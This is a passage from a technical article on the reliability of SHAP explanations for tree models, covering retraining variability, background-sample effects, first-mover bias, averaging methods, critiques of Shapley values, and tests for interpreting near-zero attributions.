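In the hospital with 1,000 patients, the ten patients on the drug fell just short of XGBoost's minimum weight, so the drug's attribution was zero for everyone. A bootstrap sample contains ten drug records on average, but about a third of samples contain enough for the first tree to split on the drug. For a patient on the drug, the test would therefore produce many zeros and some clearly positive values, a sign that the original zero was close to a cut-off. With LightGBM's default minimum of 20 cases per leaf, only about one sample in 300 contains enough drug records, so fifty rounds would probably produce only zeros.

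A single run can miss important features. In a simulation in *RoSHAP* (2026), one SHAP run put only four real features among its top 12 and gave several other real features, including the strongest, zero or near-zero importance. *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026) reports that one model in an ensemble trained on the Framingham heart data ranked diastolic and systolic blood pressure as the two most important predictors, while some of the others ranked them at the bottom.

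Each round requires one training run and one SHAP calculation, so 100 rounds take about 100 times as much computation as the original analysis. *RoSHAP* argues that ten rounds can give a useful summary, because ten bootstrap samples together include almost every case. Ten rounds are too few to catch occasional failures, though. If an attribution drops to zero in one model in 20, ten rounds will miss it 60% of the time.

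Some papers report a bootstrap without retraining. *ϕ-Table* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) resamples the explained cases and keeps the model fixed. This shows how much a global summary depends on the choice of cases, but it can't show whether another model would have used a different column. In the simulation by Caraker and colleagues, the reversal rate was about 16% with or without bootstrapping the explanations of a single model.

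### Separating the model from the background sample

If the analyst draws new background data each time, the attributions can change even when the model doesn't. To separate this effect from that of retraining, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, retrained each model five times with the explanation settings fixed, then explained one fixed model five times with different background samples of 100 cases. The four datasets covered German loans (988 cases), diabetes (392), incomes (45,960) and loan defaults (45,000), and the models ranged from single decision trees to neural networks.

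Retraining generally changed the explanations more than the background sample did on the two small datasets, but less on the two large ones. Changes from retraining are therefore the first concern when data are thin. With 45,000 cases and the usual 100 background cases, it is also worth trying a larger background.

Hwang and colleagues used Kernel SHAP, a slower method that works for any model, instead of TreeSHAP. On the three datasets with ten or fewer features, their results should match interventional TreeSHAP for a given background, because Kernel SHAP could evaluate every combination of known and unknown features. Path-dependent TreeSHAP uses no background sample, so only retraining can change its values.

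The main figures come from a neural network that stayed fixed while only the background sample changed. The three highest-ranked features differed between two runs in 28% of comparisons for the German loans, 30% for diabetes, 24% for incomes and 49% for loan defaults. In the loan-default data, even the top feature differed in 43% of comparisons. Raising the background sample from 100 to 1,600 cases reduced the top-three disagreement in that data from 49% to 19%.

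Replacing the random background with cluster centres is a common shortcut that makes repeated runs much more consistent, but the results can be consistently wrong. For a decision tree on the loan-default data, the top three features differed from those of the full-background calculation in 89% of explanations with cluster centres, compared with 6% with random samples.

### When values hold steady but ranks change

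Hwang and colleagues also measured how far the SHAP values themselves moved, using the Euclidean distance between two explanations. Essentially none of these distances exceeded the threshold for substantial disagreement, even though the top features often changed.

Suppose one run gives four features the values 0.031, 0.030, 0.029 and 0.028, and another gives them 0.029, 0.028, 0.030 and 0.031. The distance between the two explanations is only 0.004, but the fourth feature has moved from last place to first, and the second has dropped out of the top three.

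The paper's contrast between magnitudes and ranks is partly a result of its thresholds. Its formula sets the magnitude threshold for the loan-default data at about 0.125. Explanations from random backgrounds typically differed from the full-background ones by only 0.006 to 0.010, so they had almost no chance of crossing it. For ranks, any change in which features were in the top three counted. The ranks did change, but "0%" for magnitudes does not mean that the values were stable by a strict standard.

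Which measure matters depends on how the reader will use the explanation. An investigator who will follow up only the top three features needs to know whether those three change, while rank changes further down the list often mean nothing. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) compared importance rankings of 47 features from models trained with different seeds. The average rank correlation was 0.76 to 0.79 for the tree ensembles, because the many features with near-zero importance kept changing places. The top five features were steadier, with an average overlap (the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either) of 0.80 for gradient boosting and 0.76 for random forests. Between different types of model, the overlap averaged 0.44, so a seed test with one algorithm can make a ranking look more reliable than it is.

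Reporting values and ranks side by side avoids having to choose. Hwang and colleagues do this for a loan applicant with a 94% predicted chance of being a bad credit risk:

| Feature | Median SHAP value | Range over five runs | Range of ranks | Runs in top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings status | 0.055 | 0.028 to 0.065 | 1 to 4 | 3 |
| Credit amount | 0.042 | 0.018 to 0.088 | 1 to 6 | 3 |
| Existing credits | 0.004 | 0.004 to 0.084 | 2 to 11 | 1 |

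Existing credits would have looked irrelevant in most single runs, but one run gave the feature a value of 0.084. This case was unusually unstable. For the median applicant, three features stayed in the top three in at least four of the five runs. Some of the spread may also come from Kernel SHAP, which had to sample feature combinations for this 16-feature dataset. TreeSHAP would avoid the sampling variation.

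A model can be confident in a prediction whose explanation is unstable, as with the 94% prediction. On the loan-default data, explanations of confident predictions sometimes varied more than those of uncertain ones. Models of rare deaths or failures make mostly confident predictions, because nearly every risk is close to zero.

### Bounds from adding a few cases

Retraining a large model 100 times may be too expensive, or the analyst may have the model but not the training data. Zhu and colleagues instead ask how far each attribution could move if a few more cases arrived and the splits stayed the same. Because an attribution is a weighted sum of leaf values, this needs no retraining:

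$$\phi_i=\sum_{\ell} a_{i\ell}\,w_\ell,\qquad \frac{n_\ell}{N_\ell+m_\ell}\;\le\; w_\ell\;\le\;\frac{n_\ell+m_\ell}{N_\ell+m_\ell}$$

Here *w* is the value of leaf ℓ, and *a* is the weight of that leaf in the attribution of feature *i*. The leaf holds *N* training cases, *n* of which had the event, and *m* is the number of added cases whose outcomes are unknown. The lower limit applies if none of the added cases had the event, and the upper limit applies if all of them did. A leaf with 20 events in 60 cases has a value of 0.333. With one added case, the value is between 20/61 (0.328) and 21/61 (0.344).

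The analyst chooses only the total number of added cases, *s*, usually one or two. The pessimistic version of the method adds them one at a time, each to the leaf where it moves the attribution most, first to find the lowest possible attribution and then the highest. A milder version averages over random placements.

The range of possible attributions is wide for a thin leaf. In the hospital with 300 patients, suppose two of the three patients on the drug had the event, along with 28 of the other 297. If the tree splits only on the drug, the attribution for a patient taking it is 0.99 times the difference between the two leaf values, or +0.57. With *s* = 2, the worst case puts both added patients in the drug leaf. The leaf's value can then range from 2/5 to 4/5, and the attribution from +0.30 to +0.70. In the full population, where 119 of the 200 patients on the drug had the event, adding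 two patients to the drug leaf gives a range of +0.489 to +0.499.

These ranges are not confidence intervals. A standard 95% confidence interval for two events in three patients runs from about 9% to 99%, which is much wider than 2/5 to 4/5. A range around a small value can also be narrow even when the data are thin. For a patient in the 300-patient hospital who does not take the drug, the range is only −0.007 to −0.003, although it depends on the same three people.

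Zhu and colleagues use the method on a diabetes patient whom a single decision tree classed as non-diabetic. Glucose, body mass index (BMI) and age all lowered the predicted risk. With *s* = 2, the sizes of their attributions were:

| Feature | Original | Pessimistic range | Averaged range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose | 0.137 | 0.133 to 0.141 | 0.135 to 0.138 |
| BMI | 0.130 | 0.122 to 0.135 | 0.128 to 0.131 |
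| Age | 0.059 | 0.053 to 0.073 | 0.057 to 0.060 |

The pessimistic ranges for glucose and BMI overlap between 0.133 and 0.135, so we can't tell from them which feature matters more. Both ranges lie well above the one for age, so glucose and BMI are reliably the top two. Under the averaged version, glucose ranks above BMI.

Checking whether the ranges overlap is a cautious test, because the lowest value for glucose and the highest for BMI may require different outcomes in the same leaf and so can't occur together. Zhu and colleagues point out that an exact comparison bounds the difference between the two attributions, glucose minus BMI. If that difference is always positive, glucose ranks first even though the separate ranges overlap.

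To see whether the ranges track what happens in retraining, they retrained models on 100 bootstrap samples. For each explained case, they checked whether the features with wider ranges also varied more between the retrained models:

| Dataset | Rank correlation, single trees | Rank correlation, forests |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Breast cancer | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| Ionosphere (radar signals) | 0.40 | 0.80 |
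| Mortality | 0.55 | 0.90 |

For forests, the ranges are a good quick guide to which attributions are fragile. They match the bootstrap spread less closely for single trees, probably because a new sample can change a tree's splits completely, whereas a forest averages over many sets of splits. These correlations compare only the order of the widths, so the bootstrap spread could be ten times as wide as the ranges and the correlation could still be 0.90. Some of the agreement may also arise because large attributions can vary more under both methods.

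The calculation takes roughly *s* steps per leaf for each feature and case. For forests, Zhu and colleagues use an approximation that allows some impossible combinations of leaves, so the pessimistic ranges can be wider than necessary. An older method, imprecise SHAP, starts from models that predict a range of probabilities and defines the attributions differently. Zhu and colleagues note that its intervals may not contain the ordinary SHAP value of a tree model.

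The main weakness is that the splits never change. If a tree never uses a feature, all of that feature's leaf weights are zero, and both ends of its range are zero for any value of *s*. In the hospital with ten patients on the drug, XGBoost's model would therefore give the drug an attribution of exactly zero with no uncertainty, even though the first tree could split on the drug in about a third of bootstrap samples.

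### First-mover bias

Boosting can be especially unstable when features are correlated, because each tree depends on the ones before it. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, argue that whichever correlated feature the model splits on first gains a lasting advantage, which they call first-mover bias. The first tree removes part of the shared signal, and what remains tends to favour the same feature again. Over hundreds of trees, that feature accumulates credit while the other gets little.

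The paper's worked derivation doesn't establish the effect. It assumes that the outcome depends only on feature A, and that feature B is correlated with A. If their correlation is 0.9, then after a first step on A, a second step on A reduces the remaining error 1.23 times as much as a step on B would. But A had the same advantage before the first step, because A is the real cause. The paper acknowledges that when both features matter equally, this simplified form of boosting alternates between them and no bias builds up.

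Researchers simulated groups of five equally important features with a correlation of 0.9 and trained XGBoost models on them with increasing numbers of trees. As the number of trees grew, a single model concentrated more of a group's importance on one feature. When the researchers divided the same total number of trees among independently trained models and averaged the attributions, the concentration did not increase.

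A very large model, with about 15,000 trees, produced the least reproducible importance rankings of all. Overfitting may explain part of that result, since the model's prediction error was 0.733, compared with 0.613 for the usual workflow. Its rankings were still the least reproducible when the features were uncorrelated, which first-mover bias can't explain.

The size of the bias is uncertain too. Under simplifying assumptions, Caraker and colleagues derive that the first feature gets 1/(1 − ρ²) times the importance of the other, where ρ is their correlation, or 5.3 times at a correlation of 0.9. When they counted splits in real XGBoost models at that correlation, the ratio was 2.0 for trees with one split, 1.3 for trees three levels deep and 1.9 for trees six levels deep. At a correlation of 0.3, the ratios were 1.3, 1.2 and 1.7, so most of the imbalance in the deeper trees had little to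 do with correlation.

Each tree in a random forest trains separately, without depending on earlier trees. With enough trees, interchangeable features end up with nearly equal importance. This makes a forest's explanation more repeatable, but it also splits a hazard's importance among all the columns that record it, so each column gets only a small share.

### Averaging over independent models

If chance partly determines which of several correlated features a model relies on most, averaging the attributions of many models should cancel out that variation. The simplest method, seed averaging, uses perhaps 30 models trained with the same settings but different seeds.

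Caraker and colleagues propose a more elaborate version called DASH (Diversified Aggregation of SHAP). It trains 200 XGBoost models with randomly chosen settings and restricts each tree to 10% to 50% of the columns, so that different models rely on different features. It then drops the models that predict noticeably worse than the best one, selects up to 30 of the rest that use the features differently, and averages their SHAP values.

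The researchers compared both methods with the usual workflow of tuning 30 models and explaining the best. They ran every method 50 times and measured stability as the average rank correlation between the resulting importance rankings:

| Data | Usual workflow | Seed averaging | DASH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, no correlation | 0.972 | 0.975 | 0.973 |
| Simulated, correlation 0.9 | 0.958 | 0.978 | 0.977 |
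| Simulated, correlation 0.9, nonlinear effects | 0.811 | 0.857 | 0.887 |
| Breast cancer | 0.376 | 0.862 | 0.925 |
| Superconductors | 0.840 | 0.924 | 0.964 |
| California house prices | 0.969 | 0.977 | 0.978 |

The increase from 0.958 to 0.977 looks small because most of the 50 simulated features belong to groups with clearly different effects, which any method can rank. The set of top five features was much less stable, with an average overlap between runs of about 0.55 for the usual workflow, 0.86 for DASH and 0.92 for seed averaging.

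The breast cancer data have 30 measurements of cell nuclei, including radius, perimeter and area, and 21 pairs of features are correlated above 0.9. All 50 runs used the same data, so the score of 0.376 comes entirely from the choice of model. Seed averaging provides most of the improvement and is much easier to set up than DASH. DASH improves the results further when correlations overlap in complicated ways or effects are nonlinear.

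In the simulation, one run of the usual workflow took 44 seconds, DASH took 140 and seed averaging took 234. DASH was faster than seed averaging despite training more models because it computed SHAP values for only about 12 of them.

The number of models needed depends on how close two features are. To have at most a 5% chance of putting them in the wrong order, Caraker and colleagues give the approximate requirement

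$$M \ge 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

where *M* is the number of models, Δ is the average difference between the two features' importance, and σ is the standard deviation of that difference from model to model. If the difference averages 0.004 and its standard deviation is 0.008, 11 models are enough. For the hardest pair in the breast cancer data, the largest perimeter and the largest area, the formula gives about 120. In such a case, it makes more sense to report a tie. A pilot run of five models gives rough estimates of Δ and σ.

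Averaging SHAP values across retrained models also changes what the values explain. The averages describe what models of this kind tend to learn, and they add up to the difference between the models' average prediction and their average baseline. Like attributions from cross-validation, they can't replace the deployed model's own values for explaining a single decision. In that case, the analyst should report the deployed model's values alongside the range from the retrained models.

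### Stable but wrong

Averaging across models reduces the variation in importance caused by model seeds much more than the variation caused by the data. Caraker and colleagues combined seven simulated datasets with seven model seeds and measured how much each contributed to the variation. In the usual workflow, the two contributed about equally. DASH cut the seeds' contribution by 86% but the data's by only 31%. If the training data contain a chance pattern, every model can learn it, and training more models on the same data only makes the average more consistent.

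Attributions can also be stable while crediting a feature that has no effect on the outcome. In another of their simulations, the outcome depended on only one of two features, which had a correlation of 0.9. All the methods ranked the two features the same way in all 50 repetitions, for a perfect stability score of 1.000. Yet the inactive feature still received 6.8% of the importance in the usual workflow, 7.4% with seed averaging and 8.9% with DASH. At a correlation of 0.95, its share under DASH rose to 17.3%. The models did use the inactive feature, so the SHAP values accurately described the models but not what caused the outcome.

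A real hazard can also be missing from every model if they all share a setting that excludes it. DASH varies XGBoost's minimum weight, but only from 1 to 20. In the hospital where age is the only other feature, the ten patients on the drug have a total weight of about 0.9, which is below that range, so the drug's attribution would be zero in all 200 models. An analyst looking for a rare hazard should therefore include some models with a much lower minimum weight, such as 0.1.

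## Finding out why an attribution is close to zero

If every retrained model gives a feature an attribution of zero, the result is perfectly stable, but the analyst still doesn't know what produced it. A SHAP value near zero has five common causes:

| Cause | Does the model use the feature? | Which cases get a value near zero |
|---|---|---|
| The feature is unrelated to the outcome, and the model rightly ignores it | No | All |
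| The model had too few cases to learn the effect | No, or only weakly | All, or nearly all |
| Noise or a correlated feature took its place | No, or only partly | All, or nearly all |
| The case has a typical value, so its prediction sits near the baseline | Yes | Those with the common value |
| Opposite effects cancel | Yes | Those with certain combinations of values |

A harmless drug, a drug with too few users and a drug whose effect the model attributed to another column can all appear as a row of zeros in a SHAP plot. The other two causes of near-zero values are easier to spot because the same feature gets larger values for other cases, as the rare drug does for patients who take it.

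The cause matters because analysts typically delete features with low global importance, according to *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025). If the model missed a hazard because the data were thin, deleting that feature prevents the next model from learning about the hazard, even if it has more cases to learn from.

### How opposite effects cancel

Suppose a model predicts the risk of a leak at a plant from whether a valve is open and whether a pump is running. The valve is open half the time and the pump runs half the time, independently of each other. The baseline is 0.35, the average of the predictions for the four combinations of valve and pump.

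| Valve | Pump | Predicted risk | Valve's SHAP value | Pump's SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | Off | 0.1 | −0.20 | −0.05 |
| Open | Off | 0.7 | +0.20 | +0.15 |
| Closed | Running | 0.4 | 0 | +0.05 |
| Open | Running | 0.2 | 0 | −0.15 |

Suppose a plant has its valve open and its pump running. If the valve's state becomes known first, the average prediction rises from 0.35 to (0.7 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.45, so the valve contributes +0.10. If the pump's state becomes known first, the average falls to (0.4 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.30, and learning that the valve is open then lowers it to 0.20, so the valve contributes −0.10. The valve's SHAP value is the mean of these two contributions, which is zero. The pump's SHAP value is therefore −0.15, the whole difference between the average of 0.35 and this plant's prediction of 0.20.

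An operator who takes the zero to mean that the valve doesn't matter might close it. The model's predicted risk would then rise from 0.2 to 0.4.

For tree models, the SHAP package can compute interaction values, which reveal this kind of cancellation. For this plant, they split the valve's zero into +0.10 for the valve alone and −0.10 for its share of the interaction with the pump. The global ranking is also a warning sign, since the valve and the pump both have an average absolute value of 0.10.

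If the features are independent, a feature that affects the predictions must have a nonzero SHAP value in at least one possible case. Suppose the valve's value were zero in all four rows. In each row, its contribution when known second would then be the negative of its contribution when known first. The first contribution is always the average of the second over the pump's two settings, so it would equal its own negative. Both contributions would therefore be zero, and the valve would have no effect on any prediction. The same result holds for any number of independent features, but the argument fails when features are correlated.

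### What people might take a zero to show

"This feature is irrelevant" can mean several things. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, define each meaning separately. Applied to the rare drug, the definitions are:

| Kind of claim | The drug is irrelevant if |
|---|---|
| Functional | changing only the drug entry never changes the model's prediction |
| Statistical, on its own | knowing whether a patient takes the drug gives no information about the outcome |
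| Statistical, given the rest | it gives no further information once all the other features are known |
| Predictive | the best model of a chosen type predicts equally well without it |
| Causal | giving or withdrawing the drug would not change the outcome |

A SHAP value bears most directly on the functional claim, but even there the inference works in only one direction. If the prediction never depends on the drug, both variants of TreeSHAP give the drug a value of zero. But a value of zero doesn't show that the prediction never depends on the drug, as the valve example illustrates. It is unclear how often such cancellation happens in practice. Raskutti and colleagues, discussing a causal variant of Shapley values, say they know of no general condition that prevents it and no evidence that it is common.

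Going from the functional claim to a statistical one requires much stronger assumptions. Raskutti and colleagues prove that functional irrelevance is equivalent to statistical irrelevance given the other features if the function reproduces every outcome exactly, no feature is redundant, and some technical conditions hold. A model of deaths or failures doesn't reproduce every outcome exactly, and a tree's step-shaped output also violates the paper's smoothness condition. In the hospital with 1,000 patients, for example, the drug was functionally irrelevant because XGBoost's settings kept it out of the model, even though six of the ten patients who took it had the event.

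A model can use a column that adds no information beyond the other columns. For example, if two columns are identical and the model gives each half the weight, changing either one changes the prediction.

A feature can also matter even if it is uninformative on its own. Suppose a light is on when exactly one of two switches is up, and each switch is independently up half the time. Predicting the light requires knowing both switches, because one alone gives no information about it. A greedy tree algorithm struggles to find this pattern because, in a balanced sample, neither switch reduces the variance as a first split. Chance imbalances often let a deep tree find it, but a shallow tree may leave both switches out even with thousands of cases.

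Whether a model needs a feature to predict well depends on the type of model. In an example from *Null importance*, the outcome is the square of one feature, and a second column already contains that square. The second column adds no information, but a linear model needs it to predict the outcome. For tree models, it also depends on the settings. If the minimum leaf size prevents the trees from splitting on a rare drug, removing that drug's column won't make the predictions worse.

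Shapley's formula can also divide a model's accuracy, rather than a single prediction, among the features. A zero is then stronger evidence because, according to *MinShap* (2026), it implies that the feature adds nothing once all the others are known. Extra information can't make the best possible predictions worse, so no contribution is negative and contributions can't cancel out to zero. However, a feature that adds nothing once the others are known can still get a nonzero share. Suppose A influences B, B influences C, C influences the outcome, and each step adds the same amount of noise. A adds nothing once C is known, but it still gets 11% of the credit because it helps when B and C are both unknown.

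Causal claims are the hardest to support. Raskutti and colleagues show that if chance alone decides who takes a drug, the drug has no causal effect exactly when it has no statistical relationship with the outcome, ignoring other variables. In ordinary records, a drug can have either one without the other. Suppose a drug causes strokes only by raising blood pressure, and the model has both columns. Once blood pressure is known, the drug adds no information for predicting strokes, so the model may never use it. Its SHAP value would then be zero, although stopping the drug would prevent strokes.

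### The case that SHAP misidentifies relevant features

Some critics think the problem lies in Shapley values themselves, not only in how people read a zero. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) found that even exact Shapley values, which the SHAP software approximates, could be zero for features that mattered to a prediction and nonzero for features that did not. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, conclude that the whole approach is "fundamentally flawed".

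The argument depends on a strict definition of relevance. A set of features guarantees a prediction if the output stays the same whenever those features keep their present values, whatever happens to the others. A feature is relevant to the prediction if it belongs to at least one such set from which no feature can be dropped without losing the guarantee.

One example is a small decision tree with four yes/no features. It works like an alarm that sounds if its mute switch is off and exactly one of three sensors has tripped. In the case being explained, the mute switch is off, no sensor has tripped, and the alarm is silent. The three untripped sensors guarantee silence whether the mute switch is on or off, so the sensors are relevant and the switch is not. Yet if all 16 combinations are equally common, the irrelevant switch gets the largest SHAP value, +0.172, while each sensor gets −0.120.

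Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, give an example in which the only relevant feature scores zero. Their tree outputs 1 whenever the first feature is 1. If the first feature is 0, it outputs 1.5 when the second is 1 and −0.5 when the second is 0. In the case to explain, both features are 1. Changing the second feature alone does nothing, while changing the first alone moves the output to 1.5. But the first feature contributes +0.25 if it becomes known first and −0.25 if it becomes known second, so it gets zero. The second feature gets all of the +0.25 difference from the baseline. (The paper treats outputs within 0.5 of each other as the same, but the example works only with a smaller tolerance.)

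To see how often such conflicts arise, Marques-Silva and Huang examined all 65,534 non-constant yes/no functions of four yes/no features. In 11.9% of these functions, a relevant feature had a SHAP value of zero in at least one of the 16 possible cases. In 1.9%, an irrelevant feature had the largest value in at least one case. Across all the functions' cases, about 1.05 million in total, a relevant feature scored zero 43,008 times, or roughly four times per hundred cases.

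We can learn little about trained models from these percentages, because the count gives every possible function equal weight, however arbitrary, and assumes that all combinations of features are equally common. Exact cancellation is also easier when every output is 0 or 1 than when a model adds up hundreds of trees with different leaf values. In a trained model, partial cancellation that leaves a small value is a more realistic concern than an exact zero.

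### What a defender of SHAP can answer

A SHAP value is a feature's share of the difference between this prediction and the average one, whereas relevance concerns which features guarantee this prediction. Learning that the mute switch is off doubles the alarm's average output, from 3/16 to 3/8. The switch's positive SHAP value correctly reflects that increase, even though the switch can't affect the alarm while no sensor has tripped.

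*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) anticipates this defence and responds that it would be mystifying if the values had some other meaning that did not mislead human decision makers. It also quotes an early claim by Štrumbelj and Kononenko, who helped introduce Shapley values for explaining models, that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of 0.

The alarm example is consistent with that claim if "influence" covers the whole model, because the mute switch matters whenever exactly one sensor has tripped. But the critics' examples do refute the converse, that a value of 0 means no contribution. That matters more for interpreting a zero. Engineers and doctors usually want to know what could change an outcome, and they can't learn that from a SHAP value alone.

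### The proposed repairs

Létoffé and colleagues keep the Shapley formula but change the quantity it divides. One version replaces the average output with the share of cases that get the same output as the case being explained. A stricter version uses 1 if the known features guarantee that output and 0 if they don't. For the tree with the zero score, the results are:

| Quantity divided | First feature | Second feature |
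|---|---|---|
| Average output (ordinary SHAP) | 0 | +0.25 |
| Share of cases with the same output | +0.50 | 0 |
| Whether the output is guaranteed | 1 | 0 |

To run the version based on shares, the analyst only has to replace the model's output with "same prediction or not" and apply the usual software. In a test on six small decision trees, ordinary SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one in 43 of 112 cases, and the modified version never did. But those trees came from earlier work on SHAP's failures, and the modified version carries no guarantee. For the silent alarm, the modified version only reverses the signs, so the mute switch still has the largest value.

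With the stricter version, a feature scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant by the critics' definition. The mute switch gets 0 and each sensor gets 1/3. However, the paper proves that computing these scores is NP-hard for a class of logical circuits whose ordinary SHAP values can be computed efficiently.

*The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) introduced a program called nuSHAP that makes the calculation practical. nuSHAP checks whether the features guarantee the prediction within a sample of cases, rather than for all possible ones. This brings back the problem of thin data, because a combination missing from the sample can't count against a guarantee. The program also estimates its scores from random feature orders, so a relevant feature can still get zero by chance.

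Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, scored the agreement between nuSHAP and SHAP rankings from 0 to 1, with most weight on the top few features. They report "essentially no correlation". That is too strong for their decision trees, where average agreement was about 0.84 on one dataset and 0.70 on another. For boosted trees on three datasets with many more features, it was between 0.05 and 0.43. Low agreement shows that the choice between the questions the two methods answer matters in practice, but it doesn't show which ranking is more useful.

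The stricter scores can work very well for a typical case. Suppose the model of the 20,000 patients predicts "event" when the risk exceeds 0.5. For the patient over 70 who does not take the drug, the drug entry alone guarantees a prediction of "no event", so the drug scores 1 and age scores 0. Ordinary SHAP gave the drug −0.005 and age +0.025.

These scores also depend heavily on what counts as the same prediction. If the drug added 0.30 to the risk instead of 0.50, no patient's risk would exceed 0.42, so the model would predict "no event" for everyone and no feature would be relevant. The valve scores zero if risks within 0.25 of each other count as the same, although closing it doubles the predicted risk. If the model never learned to use the drug, every version of the score gives the drug zero.

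### Test 1: Is the feature in any split?

XGBoost, LightGBM and scikit-learn can all list the features their trees split on. The analyst should also confirm that the feature reached the training algorithm, since LightGBM can filter out rare features before training.

If no tree splits on the feature, the model's predictions can't depend on it, so it is fair to call the feature irrelevant to this model. The zero can't be the result of a typical value or of contributions cancelling out. The feature may still be related to the outcome, because the model may have had too little data to use it or may have used another column in its place.

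If at least one tree splits on the feature, the model may use it for some cases, and the analyst should find out which ones. A split can still have almost no effect if the leaves on both sides have similar values.

### Test 2: How many cases have the value?

The analyst counts the training cases that have the feature value and the events among them. If nobody in the training data has the value, the model can't have learned its effect, and the remaining tests can't make up for the missing evidence.

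When there are few cases, it helps to work out whether the data could have revealed an effect. Suppose the usual risk is 10% and a drug doubles it to 20%. If the drug were harmless, the probability of four or more events among ten patients taking it would be only about 1%. But if the drug doubles the risk, that many events will still occur only 12% of the time. Four events is the threshold for significance at the 5% level. With 100 patients, the threshold is 16 events, and a doubled risk would reach it 87% of the time.

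An attribution near zero can't rule out a doubled risk if only ten patients had the exposure, whatever model the analyst uses. If many patients had it, a shortage of exposed patients can't be the explanation, but the outcome may still be so rare that few of them had the event. The attribution may also have gone to a correlated feature.

### Test 3: What happens if only that value changes?

The analyst changes the feature's value for the case being explained, keeps the other features fixed and reruns the model. If the feature is continuous, the analyst tries several values across its plausible range.

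| Case with a SHAP value at or near zero | Prediction | Prediction after the change | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient over 70, not on the drug | 0.12 | 0.62 | Typical value |
| Valve open, pump running | 0.20 | 0.40 | Cancellation |
| Patient over 70 on the drug, in a model that uses only age | 0.124 | 0.124 | The model does not use the drug |

A large change means that the model uses the feature. The interaction values can then help show whether the attribution is close to zero because the feature's value is typical or because its effects cancel out.

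If the prediction doesn't change, other features may be masking the effect, just as the untripped sensors mask the effect of the mute switch. The analyst should therefore repeat the test on many cases and look at the largest changes as well as the average, because changes in opposite directions can offset each other. Opening the valve raises the predicted risk by 0.6 when the pump is off and lowers it by 0.2 when the pump is running. In an example from Raskutti and colleagues, the model multiplies two features, and the second averages zero. Changing the first feature nearly always changes the individual predictions but leaves their average the same.

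If no plausible change to the feature's value alters any prediction, the feature is irrelevant to this model over the cases tested. Some changes create combinations of feature values that never occur in reality, and predictions for those combinations are weak evidence about the world.

### Test 4: Does the error in the relevant group rise without the feature?

The analyst trains one model with the feature and another without it, then compares their errors on held-out cases. Statisticians call this leave-one-covariate-out, or LOCO. For a rare hazard, the comparison has to focus on the people exposed to it. If the model has learned the true rule for the 20,000 patients, removing the drug has this effect:

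| Held-out patients | Mean squared error with the drug | Mean squared error without it |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 0.087 | 0.089 |
| Patients on the drug | 0.240 | 0.485 |

The overall error rises by about 3%, which is easy to dismiss, but the error for patients on the drug doubles.

Comparing the errors of models trained with and without the feature is uninformative if the settings keep the feature out of both models, because the two models will be the same. At least one comparison should use settings that allow a split on the feature's rare value. The analyst should also remove every other column that carries the same information as the feature. For example, if the pharmacy's log still lists the drug, deleting the prescription column won't increase the error.

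Raskutti and colleagues show that removing features one at a time, as LOCO does, can be misleading. In simulated data with pairs of nearly identical features, LOCO scored the paired features about as low as pure noise. On 461 breast tumour samples with 300 molecular measurements, the measure proposed in *MinShap*, which takes a feature's smallest contribution to accuracy instead of its average, was zero for all 300. Yet a random forest trained on those measurements distinguished the two tumour types fairly well, with an AUC of 0.77 on held-out samples. The measurements were highly correlated, so each was easy to replace.

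A clear rise in error across several data splits shows that the feature carries predictive information. The absence of a rise is evidence against predictive value only if the exposed group is large enough to reveal a difference. With ten exposed patients, a held-out half contains about five, and one unusual outcome can change the result. Neither result shows whether the feature causes the outcome.

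### Test 5: Would the model detect a known effect?

A chemist checks a testing kit on a sample known to contain the substance. The analyst can check a model in a similar way, by planting an artificial hazard in a copy of the training data:

1. Add a yes/no column and mark as many patients as have the real exposure, with a similar mix of ages and other features.
2. Change the outcomes of the marked patients so that their risk matches a chosen strong effect.
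3. Retrain with the original settings and record the new column's attribution for the marked patients.
4. Repeat with different patients, and run the same procedure without changing any outcomes to see what attributions arise by chance.

Suppose the analyst at the hospital with 1,000 patients adds a column marking ten patients who do not take the drug, with the same age mix as the ten who do, and sets their outcomes so that six have the event. If age is the only other feature, XGBoost's minimum weight keeps the new column out of the model, as it did the drug, and the column's attribution is zero. The model would leave out a real hazard this strong too, so the drug's zero attribution is not evidence for or against the drug raising the risk of the event.

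If the model usually detects the planted effect but the real feature's attribution stays near zero, that is evidence against the real feature having an effect that large. The model could still miss a weaker effect, so the analyst should also plant smaller ones. A real feature's effect is also harder to detect than a planted one if the model can attribute it to a correlated feature.

### What the results justify

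| Result | What the analyst can write |
|---|---|
| No tree splits on the feature, or no plausible change alters any prediction | "Irrelevant to this model" |
| Changing the value alters the prediction | "The model uses this feature, although its SHAP value here is near zero" |
| The exposed group is too small, or the model misses a strong planted effect | "No evidence either way" about the real hazard |
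| The model detects a planted effect of a stated size, and removing the feature and its close substitutes does not raise the error in a large exposed group | "Evidence against a predictive effect of that size" |

In the hospital example, the drug is irrelevant to XGBoost's model, but the model provides no evidence either way about whether the drug is dangerous. Six events among ten patients are still a reason to investigate.

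An analyst can sometimes resolve a finding of "no evidence either way" without more data. If the model detects the planted effect after the analyst lowers the minimum weight or leaf size, the original settings prevented detection, and the analyst should retrain with the new ones. If the model used a correlated column in place of the feature, adding the two columns' attributions may recover the effect.

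If the exposed group is too small to reveal the effect under any reasonable settings, or if the value or combination never occurs, only more data or evidence from outside the dataset will help. The new data must include the cases that are rare or missing. Adding 90 patients who take the drug would make a doubled risk much easier to detect, but adding 10,000 who don't take it would hardly help the hospital estimate the drug's risk. If two exposures have always occurred together, the analyst needs cases in which they occur separately.

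## Reading the explanation of a single case

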